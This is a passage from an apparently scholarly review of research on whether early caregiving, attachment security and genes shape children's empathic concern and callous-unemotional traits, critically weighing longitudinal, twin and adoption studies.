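Security with friends predicted empathy about as well as security with parents did. The Chinese team takes this as a sign that children carry a stable working model from one relationship to another. A simpler explanation is that considerate teenagers have better friendships. The correlation did not change noticeably with age, but the analysis included too few young children for a strong test.

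### Which way the influence runs

Most of the pooled studies measured attachment and empathy at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. They also cannot rule out that something else, such as sensitive parenting or shared genes, contributes to both.

A baby's temperament could explain the link between secure attachment and empathy, since a calm, sociable baby might be easier to comfort and might also grow into a more sympathetic child. *Attachment and Temperament in the Early Life Course* (Groh, Narayan and colleagues, 2016) pooled 109 samples, with 11,440 children, and found that temperament differed between secure and insecure children by only 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about .07.

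A correlation of .07 between temperament and security is too small to explain much of the link between security and empathy. When a third factor produces a correlation between two others, that correlation equals the product of the third factor's correlations with each of them. Temperament could therefore produce a correlation of at most .07 between security and empathy, even if it determined empathy completely. Parents' reports of temperament are imprecise, so the true limit is probably somewhat higher. The calculation also applies only to early attachment, and does not rule out that empathic teenagers make closer friends.

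Longitudinal studies can at least establish whether attachment security or empathy came first. Martins and colleagues found only ten studies that met their standards, and four of these were longitudinal. In one, researchers observed teenagers with their friends between the ages of 16 and 18, and those who had been secure at 14 gave more empathic support. Less secure teenagers developed this ability more slowly.

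The friends' behaviour may have contributed to this result, because they asked secure teenagers for support more often, and the teenagers responded more when asked. Security may therefore have worked partly by attracting people who wanted comfort, which gave the teenagers more practice in providing it.

In *A short-term longitudinal study of correlates and sequelae of attachment security*, Rozga, Hesse and colleagues (2017) tried a similar test with much younger autistic children. Researchers have found that about half of autistic children are securely attached, although early clinicians thought they did not form normal attachments. Autistic children also tend to respond less to other people's distress, so the researchers examined whether security still makes a difference for children who find such responses harder.

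The team observed 30 preschoolers, averaging just under four years old, in the Strange Situation. Some autistic children flap their hands or walk in circles, which could look like disorganised attachment, so the coders checked whether a child behaved this way throughout the session or mainly when the parent left and returned. They classified 13 children as secure and 16 as insecure, and left one out because they could not decide.

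In a separate test, an examiner played with a toy hammer and pretended to hit her finger. She acted hurt for 30 seconds while a camera recorded the child's response, which observers rated from 1 to 6. When the team repeated the test a year later, the secure children's ratings had gone up and the insecure children's had not changed. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the children's initial language ability.

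Security came before the improvement, which gives attachment theory some support. But the secure children began with an average language age of 29 months, compared with 15 months for the others, and they were also ahead on tests that did not need language. The groups were so small and so different that adjusting statistically for language cannot reliably separate the effect of security from that of faster general development. Across both visits combined, language was a clear predictor of empathy and security was not.

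## Parents' behaviour and children's later empathy

Attachment security reflects a child's whole history with a caregiver, so a link between security and empathy does not show which of the caregiver's actions mattered. Other researchers have observed how parents treat their children and tested the children's empathy, often months or years later. Their results give some support to the idea that comforting an upset child does more for empathy than being affectionate with a contented one. But one of the larger studies found that warmth mattered about as much as comfort, and several found that children also influence how their parents behave.

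### Comfort and warmth

Many studies give mothers a single score for "sensitive" or "positive" parenting. This score does not distinguish between a mother who cuddles and laughs with her daughter all afternoon but tells her to stop being silly when she cries, and a mother who is reserved but always picks up her crying child.

Attachment theorists think that comforting an upset child increases her concern for others by giving her practice in calming down. If they are right, cuddling her when she is already happy should increase that concern less.

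In *Untangling the links of parental responsiveness to distress and warmth*, Davidov and Grusec (2006) tested this with 106 children aged six to eight. According to *dissecting good parenting* (2006), a blog summary of the study, they used reports from parents and teachers, filmed some parents with their children, and tested the children's empathy by acting out scenes with dolls.

Mothers who responded better to their children's distress had children who were more empathic and more prosocial. Mothers' warmth did not predict empathy, but children with warmer mothers were better at controlling positive feelings, such as excitement, and boys with warmer mothers were also more popular. Fathers' responsiveness to distress predicted how well children managed negative feelings but was not linked to empathy.

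Children's control of negative feelings statistically explained at least part of the link between parents' comforting and children's empathy, which fits the idea that comfort works by teaching children to calm down. However, Davidov and Grusec measured parents and children at the same stage of childhood, and they acknowledged that the influence could run from child to parent. A calm, sympathetic seven-year-old may be easier to comfort than an angry one.

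Almost twenty years later, Davidov and another team tested the same idea in infants. Orlitsky, Davidov and colleagues (2025), in *Which Aspects of Parenting Predict the Development of Empathic Concern During Infancy?*, followed 165 Israeli infants from 3 to 18 months. At 3 and 6 months, they separately scored how the mother responded to the baby's distress, how she responded to the baby's other signals, and how much affection she showed when the baby was not upset. They also tested the infants' concern at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months, using three examples of someone in distress each time.

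When the team considered all three together, only responsiveness to distress predicted later concern, as they had expected. Responsiveness to distress predicted later concern even after they accounted for the infants' earlier concern. Speidel and colleagues report that the higher empathy appeared at 12 and 18 months.

This is stronger evidence than the study of schoolchildren, because the mothers' behaviour came first. But adjusting for earlier concern removes only what the earlier test measured, and concern at three months consists of faint facial expressions that some researchers don't accept as concern. If the score is a poor measure of a baby's disposition, adjusting for it does little to rule out that disposition as the explanation.

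The result also doesn't mean that warmth has no effect. Mothers who are good at comforting tend to be warm as well, so the analysis relies on the few who are much stronger in one than the other. A small difference in how accurately researchers measured the two can then determine which one appears to matter.

### When mothers lack both

Wright, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Maternal sensitivity to distress, attachment and the development of callous‐unemotional traits*, also expected comfort, but not warmth, to matter. They filmed 272 first-time mothers from the Wirral, near Liverpool, playing with their seven-month-old babies for 15 minutes. Raters scored each mother from 1 to 5 on four aspects of her behaviour. The mothers rated their children's callous-unemotional traits at ages two and a half, three and a half, and five, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score.

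Younger mothers, mothers in deprived areas and mothers whose partners had abused them psychologically tended to be less warm and less responsive. The researchers adjusted for all three, and for the mother's depression and the baby's fearfulness. A negative number in the table means that children whose mothers scored higher had fewer callous-unemotional traits.

| Mother's behaviour at seven months | Correlation with callous-unemotional traits | Effect after adjustment | Plausible range |
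|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness to distress | −.27 | −.20 | −.34 to −.05 |
| Warmth | −.25 | −.18 | −.33 to −.03 |
| Responsiveness to other signals | −.19 | −.13 | −.27 to .02 |
| Intrusiveness | .09 | −.05 | −.19 to .08 |

Warmth and responsiveness to distress were both still associated with the children's traits after adjustment. An effect of −.20 means that a difference of one standard deviation in how mothers responded to distress went with a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in the children's traits. The plausible ranges for the first three behaviours overlap so much that the study cannot show which matters most. Only warmth clearly added anything beyond the general quality of parenting shared by all four behaviours.

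Wright and colleagues found that callous-unemotional traits were high in children whose mothers were low on both warmth and comforting their babies when upset, but not in children whose mothers were low on only one. Warmth and comfort may therefore each make up for a lack of the other, though they say that other studies need to confirm this.

The researchers' filming method may have made comfort and warmth harder to separate. Sixty-five of the babies never got upset during the play session, so the researchers used their mothers' other scores to estimate how the mothers would have responded to distress. The other babies were upset for just over two minutes on average. A mother who responds well when her baby frets over a toy may not respond as well when the baby is frightened or in pain.

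The results don't fit attachment theory well. Mothers who responded better to distress were slightly more likely to have securely attached babies at 14 months, but neither insecure nor disorganised attachment predicted callous-unemotional traits. If comfort reduced these traits, it seems to have done so in some way other than through attachment, such as imitation. The researchers acknowledge that a finer measure than the attachment categories might have produced a different result.

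Another weakness is that mothers rated their own children. A mother who doesn't notice distress may also fail to notice her child's sympathy. Wright and colleagues cite a study by Luna Centifanti, Elizabeth Meins and Charles Fernyhough that avoids this problem. The three researchers assessed how aware mothers were of their eight-month-olds' states of mind, and this predicted how callous and unemotional the children said they were at age ten. In a randomised trial of foster care, carers' responsiveness to distress also predicted fewer callous and unemotional traits in early adolescence, while their warmth did not.

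### Synchrony and sensitivity in calm moments

Babies spend much of their time with their parents without needing comfort. During this time, a baby might coo and her father coo back, or she might look away and he might wait until she turns to him again. Psychologists call such coordinated exchanges synchrony. The psychologist Ruth Feldman studied how synchrony between mothers and infants relates to children's later moral development. Speidel and colleagues cite her 2007 work as evidence that synchrony in the first year predicts empathy in childhood and adolescence.

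If synchrony contributes to empathy, comfort can't be the whole explanation. But a high synchrony score partly reflects the baby's own sociability, because a sociable baby makes it easy for a parent to keep an exchange going. She may also grow into an empathic teenager whatever her parents do.

Shorter studies have linked parents' general responsiveness to children's concern. *The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development* describes one, by Tracy Spinrad and Cynthia Stifter, in which mothers' responsiveness at 10 months predicted more concerned attention and less personal distress at 18 months. Attachment theorists predict this combination. In another study, responsiveness and shared good moods at 9 and 14 months were associated with more empathy at 22 months.

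Paulus and colleagues, who compared infants' reactions to crying and laughing adults, found much less. They rated mothers' sensitivity during play at six months, then tested whether it predicted growth in infants' concern for the mother and for the experimenter over three periods. Only one of the six results was clearly different from zero. Infants with more sensitive mothers gained more concern for the experimenter between 10 and 14 months, with an effect of .25. The effect on concern for the mother over the same period was −.11.

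Even that one positive result needs careful interpretation. To save effort, the researchers tested half the infants at 10 months and the other half at 14 months, then filled the gaps with statistical estimates. This method is legitimate, but it means that sensitivity predicted growth that the researchers had estimated, not observed in any individual child.

The five null results could mean that parents' sensitivity has little influence on children's early concern. They could also occur if concern depends on how parents comfort their children, because a play session shows little comforting.

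### Explaining the harm a child has caused

When a child has hurt someone, some parents explain what the victim feels, a practice called induction. In 1979 Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, Marian Radke-Yarrow and Robert King reported a link between such explanations by mothers and their children's attempts to help people in distress. Unlike comforting the child, induction directs the child's attention to another person.

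In *Parent talk about the wellbeing of others in disciplinary situations*, Du, Buchanan and colleagues (2019) studied whether such talk was related to empathy in 51 children aged 5 to 12, measuring empathy by how the children shared stickers. The two were related in the younger children, but the sample was too small and its age range too wide to show when the link fades. Children who are often told to think of others may also share their stickers because they know what adults expect.

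A related habit is emotion coaching, in which parents discuss a child's anger or sadness rather than only trying to stop it. Ornaghi, Conte and Grazzani (2020), in *Empathy in Toddlers*, gave questionnaires to the mothers of 320 Italian two-year-olds. Mothers who reported more coaching rated their toddlers as more empathic, but the correlation was only .17, equivalent to 3% of the variation in empathy ratings. The toddlers' ability to regulate emotion correlated much more strongly with empathy, at .40.

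The mothers supplied all the ratings, so shared-informant bias may have inflated even this weak link with coaching. Coaching was unrelated to emotional contagion and more closely related to how much attention toddlers paid to other people's feelings. That fits the idea that talking about feelings teaches children to pay attention to them, though a mother who is interested in emotions may also be more likely to notice when her child is watching someone cry.

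### How children affect the care they get

The same parenting can have different effects on different children. Speidel and colleagues describe a study by Wagers and Kiel in which mothers' warmth predicted more empathy in toddlers who were low in inhibition (not very wary of new people and situations). In highly inhibited toddlers, more reasoning from the mother was associated with less empathy. An inhibited child might take an explanation of the harm they caused as a rebuke and become too upset to think about the victim.

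Grazyna Kochanska, however, found that mothers' responsiveness promoted prosocial behaviour most in fearful four-year-olds. Responsiveness, warmth and reasoning are different things, so these findings don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to say which children benefit most from good care.

Paulus and colleagues found that, among easily upset infants, the link between a mother's sensitivity and growth in her infant's concern reversed with age. Between 6 and 10 months, concern for the mother grew faster in infants with sensitive mothers. Between 14 and 18 months, infants with sensitive mothers gained less concern, both for their mothers and for the experimenter. The researchers suggest that sensitive care first helps babies express feelings and later helps them stay calm, which might leave them less affected by someone else's distress. That would conflict with the theory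 that calm children show more concern.

The reversal may be noise, because 127 infants is a small sample for detecting this kind of interaction and the mothers rated temperament.

Children's concern can also change how parents behave. Lindsey Partington and Paul Hastings followed mothers and children in two North American samples. As Speidel and colleagues report, mothers' warmth and reasoning predicted children's later concern, and children's concern also predicted how their mothers later treated them. Mothers of boys who showed more concern later reasoned with them less, perhaps because they thought these boys already understood other people's feelings.

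If the kindest boys get the fewest explanations from their mothers, a researcher who measures mothers and sons only once could conclude that explanations are useless or even harmful, although they may have helped make the boys kind.

Some relevant differences between babies appear very early. Wright and colleagues cite earlier work on the Wirral families, in which babies who showed less preference for a human face over an object at five weeks had more callous-unemotional traits at two and a half. Five weeks of care could have had some effect, but a baby who looks less at faces may also give her mother fewer chances to respond.

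The child's contribution is a particular problem in *The relationship between maternal and infant empathy* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers visited 33 Chinese mothers and their children, aged 11 to 30 months, and filmed them playing together. The mother and then a researcher pretended to be hurt. Responsive parenting correlated at .70 with the child's concern for the mother, far higher than in the other studies. Mothers who rated themselves as more empathic also had more empathic children, and responsive parenting statistically accounted for that link.

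A correlation of .70 is too high to accept as accurate. With 33 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .47 to .84. Staged tests of concern are also unreliable, and two of them correlated at only .24 for the Colorado twins. If the same is true here, a lasting feature of a mother or child should correlate with a single test at no more than about .49, the square root of .24.

The scoring probably explains much of the excess. Raters judged the mother and child as a pair, so a cheerful, cooperative child raised her mother's score for responsive parenting. The child's good mood could also have made her more attentive when her mother pretended to be hurt during the same visit. Liu and colleagues left the children's responses to the researcher out of this analysis, although concern for a stranger would have been a better test of whether good care makes children more concerned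 about people in general.

### Different cultures and different carers

One mother may soothe her baby by talking, and another by holding the baby close without a word. Researchers using a scale based on smiles and conversation would rate the second mother too low. Speidel and colleagues suggest that warmth and responsiveness may matter in every culture because they meet needs that all children share, even though the behaviour that meets those needs varies.

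The studies so far can't test this idea well. In the Wirral study, 96% of the mothers were White British, and both of Partington and Hastings's samples were mostly white. There is also research from Israel and China, but the studies use different measures, so their results may differ for reasons other than culture.

Children also receive care from people other than their parents. Speidel and colleagues describe research in which older and younger siblings influenced each other's empathy over 18 months. Warm relationships with teachers are also associated with greater empathy, in some studies more strongly than family relationships are. A child whose parents rarely comfort her may therefore get comfort, or learn how to give it, from someone else, which can't be detected by observing only mothers.

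Poor care often comes with other hardships, and findings on how these relate to empathy are mixed. Speidel and colleagues cite a review of 43 studies of early adversity, a category that included far more than poor parenting. Adversity was linked to less empathy in 19 studies and more empathy in 15, while 12 found no link. These counts add up to more than 43, presumably because some studies had more than one result.

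One explanation for the increases is that people who have suffered become more sensitive to suffering in others. This gives some support to the needs claim, since it makes a person's own vulnerability a source of concern for others. But children who have suffered have usually had some care as well, and supportive relationships seem to be one thing that helps children facing adversity become prosocial. These studies therefore don't show that suffering without care is enough to produce concern.

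### What measuring care first can establish

The main advantage of the Israeli infant study over the study of six- to eight-year-olds is that it measured mothers' behaviour when their babies were three months old and the children's concern at 18 months, so the later concern cannot have caused the earlier behaviour. The babies could still have influenced their mothers' behaviour, however, because mother and baby affect each other from birth.

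Measuring a mother's care early also does not show that early care affects later empathy, because her later care could be responsible. To separate the two, researchers need to measure care at both ages, as Pannebakker did with the Dutch girls.

Measuring parents and children repeatedly, as Partington and Hastings did, helps to show how each changes in response to the other. But it can't account for an unmeasured cause that affects both. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their own results could have such a cause, because a mother who readily notices distress may pass on genes that make her child notice it too.

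## Twin and adoption studies

Parents give their children genes as well as care. A sympathetic mother may comfort her baby well and also pass on genes for sympathy, so her child could grow up concerned about others even if the comforting had no effect. This could explain many of the correlations between care and concern, because most of the children studied lived with their biological parents.

Parents who raise their biological children provide both genes and care, so the two can be correlated without the child doing anything. Psychologists call this passive gene-environment correlation. A child's genes can also affect the care she gets by influencing her behaviour. *The etiology of the association between parental nurturance and youth antisocial behavior* describes a study by Ge and colleagues of 45 adopted children aged 12 to 18. Those with a higher genetic risk of behaviour problems received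 less affection and harsher discipline from their adoptive parents, who had not given them those genes.

Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek (2025), in *Annual Research Review*, warn that observational studies exaggerate the effects of many supposed causes of antisocial behaviour. Twin and adoption studies can show how much of the link between early caregiving and empathic concern remains after accounting for genes.

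### How twin studies work

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together with the same parents, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are probably responsible for the difference.

Researchers use this comparison to divide the differences between children into three parts. Heritability is the share that genetic differences account for. Shared environment covers influences that make children in one family alike, which could include a mother who comforts all her children well. Non-shared environment covers whatever makes twins differ despite having the same genes and home, such as an illness or a different teacher. It usually includes measurement error, because a coder's mistake about one twin also makes the pair look different.

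Suppose that scores for concern correlate at .48 in identical twins and .24 in fraternal twins. These numbers are invented. The resemblance between identical twins comes from all of the heritability plus the shared environment. The resemblance between fraternal twins comes from half the heritability plus the shared environment. The gap between the two correlations is therefore half the heritability, which gives:

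- Heritability: 2 × (.48 − .24) = .48
- Shared environment: .48 − .48 = 0
- Non-shared environment and error: 1 − .48 = .52

If the fraternal twins had correlated at .40 instead, heritability would be only .16 and shared environment would be .32. The estimate for shared environment is the amount by which the fraternal twins' correlation exceeds half the heritability.

The twin method assumes that parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect empathic concern. If they do, the heritability estimate will be too high. An environmental influence counts as shared only if it makes the twins more alike. A divorce that makes one twin more sympathetic and the other more withdrawn counts as non-shared, even though both lived through it.

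### Twins in the second and third years

Knafo and colleagues applied this method to the Colorado toddlers (230 identical and 179 fraternal pairs), who had watched adults pretend to hurt themselves. A different observer scored each twin in a pair, so that one child's reaction could not influence the other's score.

The researchers estimated the common factor behind concern and inquiry (the child's attempts to work out what had happened) towards both adults. In a second analysis, they used a simple average of the four scores for the 292 pairs with complete data. The table shows the share of the differences between children that each source accounts for.

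| Age in months | Common factor: genes | Common factor: shared environment | Common factor: non-shared | Average score: genes | Average score: shared environment | Average score: non-shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | .69 | .31 | 0 | .43 | .57 |
| 20 | 0 | .56 | .44 | .09 | .34 | .57 |
| 24 | .34 | .30 | .36 | .24 | .24 | .52 |
| 36 | .47 | 0 | .53 | .25 | .09 | .66 |

In both analyses, genetic influence grew with age and the influence of shared environment faded. In the second, new genetic effects appeared at 20 and 24 months, but not at 36 months. The shared environmental effects at later ages were those already present at 14 months, and they weakened over time. This would fit a strong early effect of family life that mostly wears off by age three.

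Heritability of the common factor could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to .74 at 24 months, and from .26 to .66 at 36 months.

A bigger problem for research on concern is that the large shared-environment effect on the common factor reflects curiosity more than sympathy. At 14 months, this factor explained 58% of the differences in inquiry towards the mother but only 26% of the differences in concern for her. For the examiner, the figures were 40% and 13%.

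The results for concern alone are quite different. At 14 months, concern for the mother correlated at .18 in identical twins and .10 in fraternal twins; for the examiner, the correlations were .25 and .12. By the simple formula, shared environment accounts for about 2% of the differences in concern for the mother and none for the examiner. These correlations are too low and too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, but there is little sign that family life made the twins alike in concern, even at 14 months.

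Most of the genetic influence not captured by the common factor affected responses to the examiner. Knafo and colleagues suggest that toddlers have already developed habits for dealing with their mothers, so their natural inclinations are easier to see with a stranger.

### Older children and adults

*The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues, 2020) pooled twin studies of people of various ages. It estimated heritability at 48% for affective empathy (plausible range 41% to 51%) and 27% for cognitive empathy (18% to 36%). When researchers tested cognitive empathy with tasks, shared environment accounted for an estimated 12% of the differences between people (3% to 21%).

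Families may therefore influence how well children understand feelings more than whether they respond to them. This would fit the idea that children learn from parents who explain what a crying child feels. It would give less support to theories that being comforted makes a child care more, because concern is an emotional response rather than an understanding of feelings.

Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019), in *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, tested how well seven-year-old Israeli twins recognized emotions. The children saw 24 photographs of faces and heard 24 recordings of one neutral sentence spoken in different tones, and had to say whether each person was happy, sad, angry or afraid. Shared environment accounted for 44% of the differences in their scores, and genes for none.

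The sample was small, with 59 identical pairs and just over 110 fraternal pairs, and the fraternal twins were more alike than the identical ones (.49 against .35). The twin model doesn't predict this, so it is probably due to chance. Schapira and colleagues also cite a study of 957 older twins in which genes accounted for 34% to 57% of the differences in recognising emotions from faces, and shared environment for at most 12%.

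Parents' ratings tend to give very different results from tests. In *The prosocial personality and its facets*, Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015) asked mothers from the same Israeli project to rate their seven-year-olds on items such as getting upset when others cry. The heritability of empathic concern was 76%, and the estimated effect of shared environment was zero.

However, the mothers' ratings correlated at .78 for identical twins and only .20 for fraternal twins. With these numbers, the simple formula gives an impossible heritability of 116%. One likely explanation is that mothers exaggerate the differences between fraternal twins, calling one "the kind one" because her brother is less kind. Certain combinations of genes could also make identical twins unusually alike. The statistical model that Knafo-Noam and colleagues used keeps the estimate below 100%, but it doesn't remove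 bias from the ratings.

### The case against parental influence

The psychologists Judith Rich Harris and Robert Plomin are the best-known defenders of a sceptical reading of such results. In twin studies of many personality traits, genes matter a good deal and shared environment very little. The sceptics argue that if parents shaped their children's personalities, children of the same parents would be more alike than their genes make them. Since they mostly aren't, the sceptics conclude that parents probably have little lasting influence on how their children differ.

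To explain the remaining differences, Harris proposed that children learn how to behave outside the home mainly from other children, and that what they learn from their parents applies mainly at home. Plomin instead thinks that non-shared influences are mostly chance events with no lasting pattern. The argument is about ordinary families and does not rule out serious harm from abuse or neglect.

Twin and adoption findings on empathic concern directly challenge the weak care claim. If sensitive parents generally made their children more concerned about others, siblings with the same mother should score alike, high if she is very sensitive and low if she is insensitive. This similarity would appear as a shared environmental effect, but researchers usually find little or no such effect on affective empathy after the toddler years.

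One weakness of this argument is that a correlation psychologists would take seriously can account for only a small share of the differences between children. In the Wirral study, mothers' responsiveness to distress correlated −.27 with callous-unemotional traits. Even if responsiveness caused the whole correlation and affected siblings equally, it would add only about 7% of the variance to shared environment. A study of a few hundred twin pairs can easily miss an effect of that size and report zero.

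Very large twin studies can detect a small effect of shared environment. In a British sample of 6,743 pairs, it accounted for 7% of the differences in callous-unemotional traits, with a plausible range of 3% to 10%. This doesn't show that parenting was responsible, since the same parent usually rated both twins, and a parent who rated both generously would make them look more alike.

Parents can also affect their children without making them alike. They may treat siblings differently, or the same care may affect one child more than another. Both would count as non-shared environment, so the sceptics' argument would not account for this kind of parental influence. To detect it, researchers have to measure what parents do.

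### Identical twins whose parents treat them differently

If a mother is warmer towards one identical twin and that twin turns out kinder, genes can't explain the difference. In *Parenting Is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018) compared 227 pairs of identical twins from Michigan, many from poor families. They combined mothers' and fathers' reports of their warmth and harshness towards each child, and asked mothers to rate the children's traits.

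The twin who received harsher parenting had more callous-unemotional traits and was more aggressive than the co-twin. The twin who received warmer parenting had fewer of these traits, but warmth was not linked to aggression.

Mothers supplied all the trait ratings and some of the reports of parenting, so shared-informant bias may explain part of the link. Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021) studied some of the Michigan families again when the twins were about 14 on average, in *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*. Mothers, fathers and the twins rated the traits, so the researchers could test whether the link remained when different people described the parenting and the child.

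The table shows how closely differences in treatment matched differences in traits in up to 109 identical pairs. A positive number means the twin with more of that treatment had more callous-unemotional traits.

| Treatment and who reported it | Traits rated by mother | Traits rated by father | Traits rated by the twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's harshness, by mother | .35 | .41 | .15 |
| Father's harshness, by father | .25 | .53 | .05 |
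| Mother's harshness, by the twins | .13 | .23 | .26 |
| Mother's warmth, by mother | −.31 | −.29 | −.09 |
| Father's warmth, by father | −.15 | −.24 | −.16 |
| Mother's warmth, by the twins | −.20 | −.26 | −.26 |

Every result is in the direction that the claims about caregiving predict. The most convincing is .41, for mothers' reports of harshness and fathers' ratings of the traits. It was the only result from two different informants that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Parents' reports of how they treated the twins had little connection with the twins' ratings of themselves, so the family's shared view of which twin is difficult may explain part of the pattern.

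Identical twins can also differ before their parents treat them differently. One may have been ill as a baby, or had a harder birth, and may provoke more anger as a result. Studies that follow twins over time can help to show whether the differences between the twins or the differences in their treatment came first, and this evidence gives less support to parental influence. Dotterer and colleagues report that Essi Viding's team found the expected link between differences in discipline and differences in traits at age seven. But differences in discipline at seven did not predict differences in traits at 12 once the researchers accounted for the traits at seven.

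Studies that compare identical twins with each other can only detect the effects of unequal treatment. If a mother comforted both her twins tenderly and both became kind as a result, the comparison would not detect her influence. Many parents do treat their twins much alike. In Dotterer and colleagues' study, mothers' reports of their warmth towards one identical twin correlated at .70 with their warmth towards the other, and for fathers the correlation was .86.

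Observers also see similarities in how parents treat twins, though weaker ones. In *Parental differential treatment and symptoms of child psychopathology*, parents' observed warmth towards one identical twin correlated with their warmth towards the other at .35 for girls and .57 for boys. The correlations for same-sex fraternal twins were almost the same, at .32 and .57. If parents were warm mainly in response to their children's genes, they should have treated identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. Intrusive parenting did follow that pattern in boys, correlating at .51 for identical twins and .14 for fraternal twins.

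Parents' warmth in this study seems to have depended little on their children's inherited traits, which weakens one part of the genetic objection. Warm parents may still pass on genes for sympathy, a possibility that adoption studies address more directly.

### Adopted children

Adoptive parents usually share no more genes with their child than strangers do. If warm adoptive parents have more sympathetic children, the parents can't have passed on that sympathy genetically. Researchers can also study the birth parents, who gave the child genes but didn't raise him or her.

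*Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes two analyses of an American project that followed 561 adopted children, their adoptive families and their biological mothers. Half the children had joined their new families within two days of birth. In the first analysis, children whose biological mothers were fearless tended to be fearless at 18 months and to show more callous-unemotional behaviour at 27 months. Very positive parenting by the adoptive mother reduced this inherited risk.

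In the second analysis, the researchers asked the biological mothers about their own serious antisocial and illegal behaviour. They also filmed adoptive mothers and their 18-month-olds tidying up for three minutes, and counted how often the mothers said things like "good job". Nine months later, the adoptive mothers rated the children's callous-unemotional behaviour.

Both biological and adoptive mothers seemed to matter for children's callous-unemotional behaviour. Children scored higher if their biological mothers reported more serious antisocial behaviour (an effect of .16) and lower if their adoptive mothers praised them more (−.19). The association with praise remained after the researchers adjusted for the children's callous-unemotional behaviour at 18 months, which makes it less likely that it arose simply because difficult toddlers were getting less praise.

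Adoptive mothers' praise also seemed to weaken the effect of inherited risk. The biological mother's antisocial behaviour had an effect of .24 on the child's callous-unemotional behaviour when the adoptive mother gave little praise, and .01 when she gave a lot.

This study is better evidence for the weak care claim than a correlation in biological families, because the parents did not share the children's genes. Observers also measured praise on film, so the link doesn't depend on a mother's opinion of both her parenting and her child. But the effect is modest, and three minutes of tidying up is a small sample of a mother's behaviour that doesn't show how she responds when her child is hurt. The study supports a link with encouragement, and perhaps warmth, more than one with comfort.

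Adoption studies don't fully separate genetic from prenatal influences either, because the biological mother also carries the child through pregnancy, when smoking or illness could affect the baby. The researchers adjusted for complications around birth, but such adjustments are never complete.

### Callous-unemotional traits with and without anxiety

Children may develop callous-unemotional traits for different reasons. Psychologists call the traits "primary" in children who seem calm and fearless, and "secondary" in those who are anxious. Many suspect that primary traits are mostly genetic, and that secondary traits are a way of adapting to abuse or other hardship. A child who has learned that nobody will help may shut down her feelings, much as Bowlby thought the affectionless children he studied had done.

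If this is right, heritability should be lower in anxious children. An earlier British study found only weak evidence of this. Among seven-year-olds in the top tenth for callous-unemotional traits, heritability was .75 in 627 children with low anxiety and .66 in 119 with high anxiety, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues (2026), in *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits*, tested the idea in two larger samples. One was 1,196 Michigan twins aged 6 to 11 from neighbourhoods with above-average poverty, and the other was the British sample of 6,743 pairs, all aged seven. Parents rated both anxiety and callous-unemotional traits. The table gives the results for all the children together, before the researchers took anxiety into account.

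| Sample | Correlation in identical twins | Correlation in fraternal twins | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | .46 | .20 | .51 | 0 | .49 |
| Britain | .65 | .37 | .59 | .07 | .34 |

In both samples, non-shared environmental influences on the traits were greater in more anxious children. Genetic influence was weaker in more anxious children in the British sample. It seemed weaker in the Michigan sample too, but that difference could have been due to chance.

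The size of the change is easier to see in the simpler British model, which leaves out shared environment. The paper's estimates imply that genes account for about 87% of the differences in traits among children with the lowest anxiety scores, and about 49% among those halfway up the scale. Most of this change comes from non-shared environmental variation, which grows about fivefold, from .12 to .60, while genetic variation falls only from .76 to .58.

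The fall in genetic influence is less certain than the rise in non-shared environmental influence. When Tomlinson and colleagues let the effect of shared environment vary with anxiety as well, genetic influence rose with anxiety instead of falling, while non-shared influence still rose. They think the reversal came from estimating changes in a tiny shared-environment effect, which can make estimates unstable. But the fuller model fitted the British data better, by more than 100 points on each of the two standard measures they used.

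Those non-shared influences are still unidentified. Neither sample had a measure of trauma, and neglect at home may harm both twins, which could make them more alike. The British questionnaire also had only seven items on these traits, and answers to them were not closely correlated. If parents find anxious children harder to read, their ratings of those children would contain more error, which would inflate the estimate of non-shared influences. The study fits the idea that some children become callous because of how others have treated them, but did not test it directly.

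### What heritability cannot show about missing care

Heritability is the share of the differences between children, in a particular group living in particular conditions, that is due to genetic differences. It does not measure how much of any one child's concern comes from her genes. A heritability of 48% does not mean that care can affect only the other 52%.

These twin and adoption samples contain few children who grew up with almost no responsive care. Most of the twins had parents who were willing to take part in research, often repeatedly. Knafo and colleagues also selected babies with healthier birth weights. The Michigan researchers deliberately included poorer neighbourhoods, but poor parents can be as responsive as rich ones. Adoption agencies usually screen parents, and many adoptive families in the American project earned more than $100,000 a year.

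Suppose that never being comforted lowers a child's empathic concern by three standard deviations, so that a typical neglected child scores below more than 99% of other children. Suppose also that its heritability is 48% among children who are comforted.

If one family in a thousand never comforts its children, the harm to those children, though enormous, accounts for less than 1% of the variation in empathic concern, and heritability stays at about 48%. If one family in ten is like this, the same harm accounts for 45% of the variation, and heritability falls to about 27%. Heritability falls because more children are neglected, even though neglect harms each of them just as much as before.

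So the twin results neither count against the strong care claim nor support the needs claim. The twins had needs from birth, but someone met those needs and probably comforted the twins too.

Even a large genetic effect may depend on care. Suppose some babies inherit a sociable temperament, that adults comfort sociable babies more, and that this comfort makes the babies more concerned about others. Identical twins would have similar temperaments, receive similar amounts of comfort and show similar concern. The whole effect would appear as genetic in a twin study, although it would disappear if nobody comforted the babies.

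## Children raised in institutions

Nearly all the twins in these studies had a parent who comforted them. Babies in some orphanages had no one who did this regularly. They got hungry, cold and frightened like any other infant, but the adults who fed and changed them came and went. If having needs is enough to produce concern for others, these children should grow up about as concerned as anyone else, but if concern depends on having been cared for, many should grow up less concerned.

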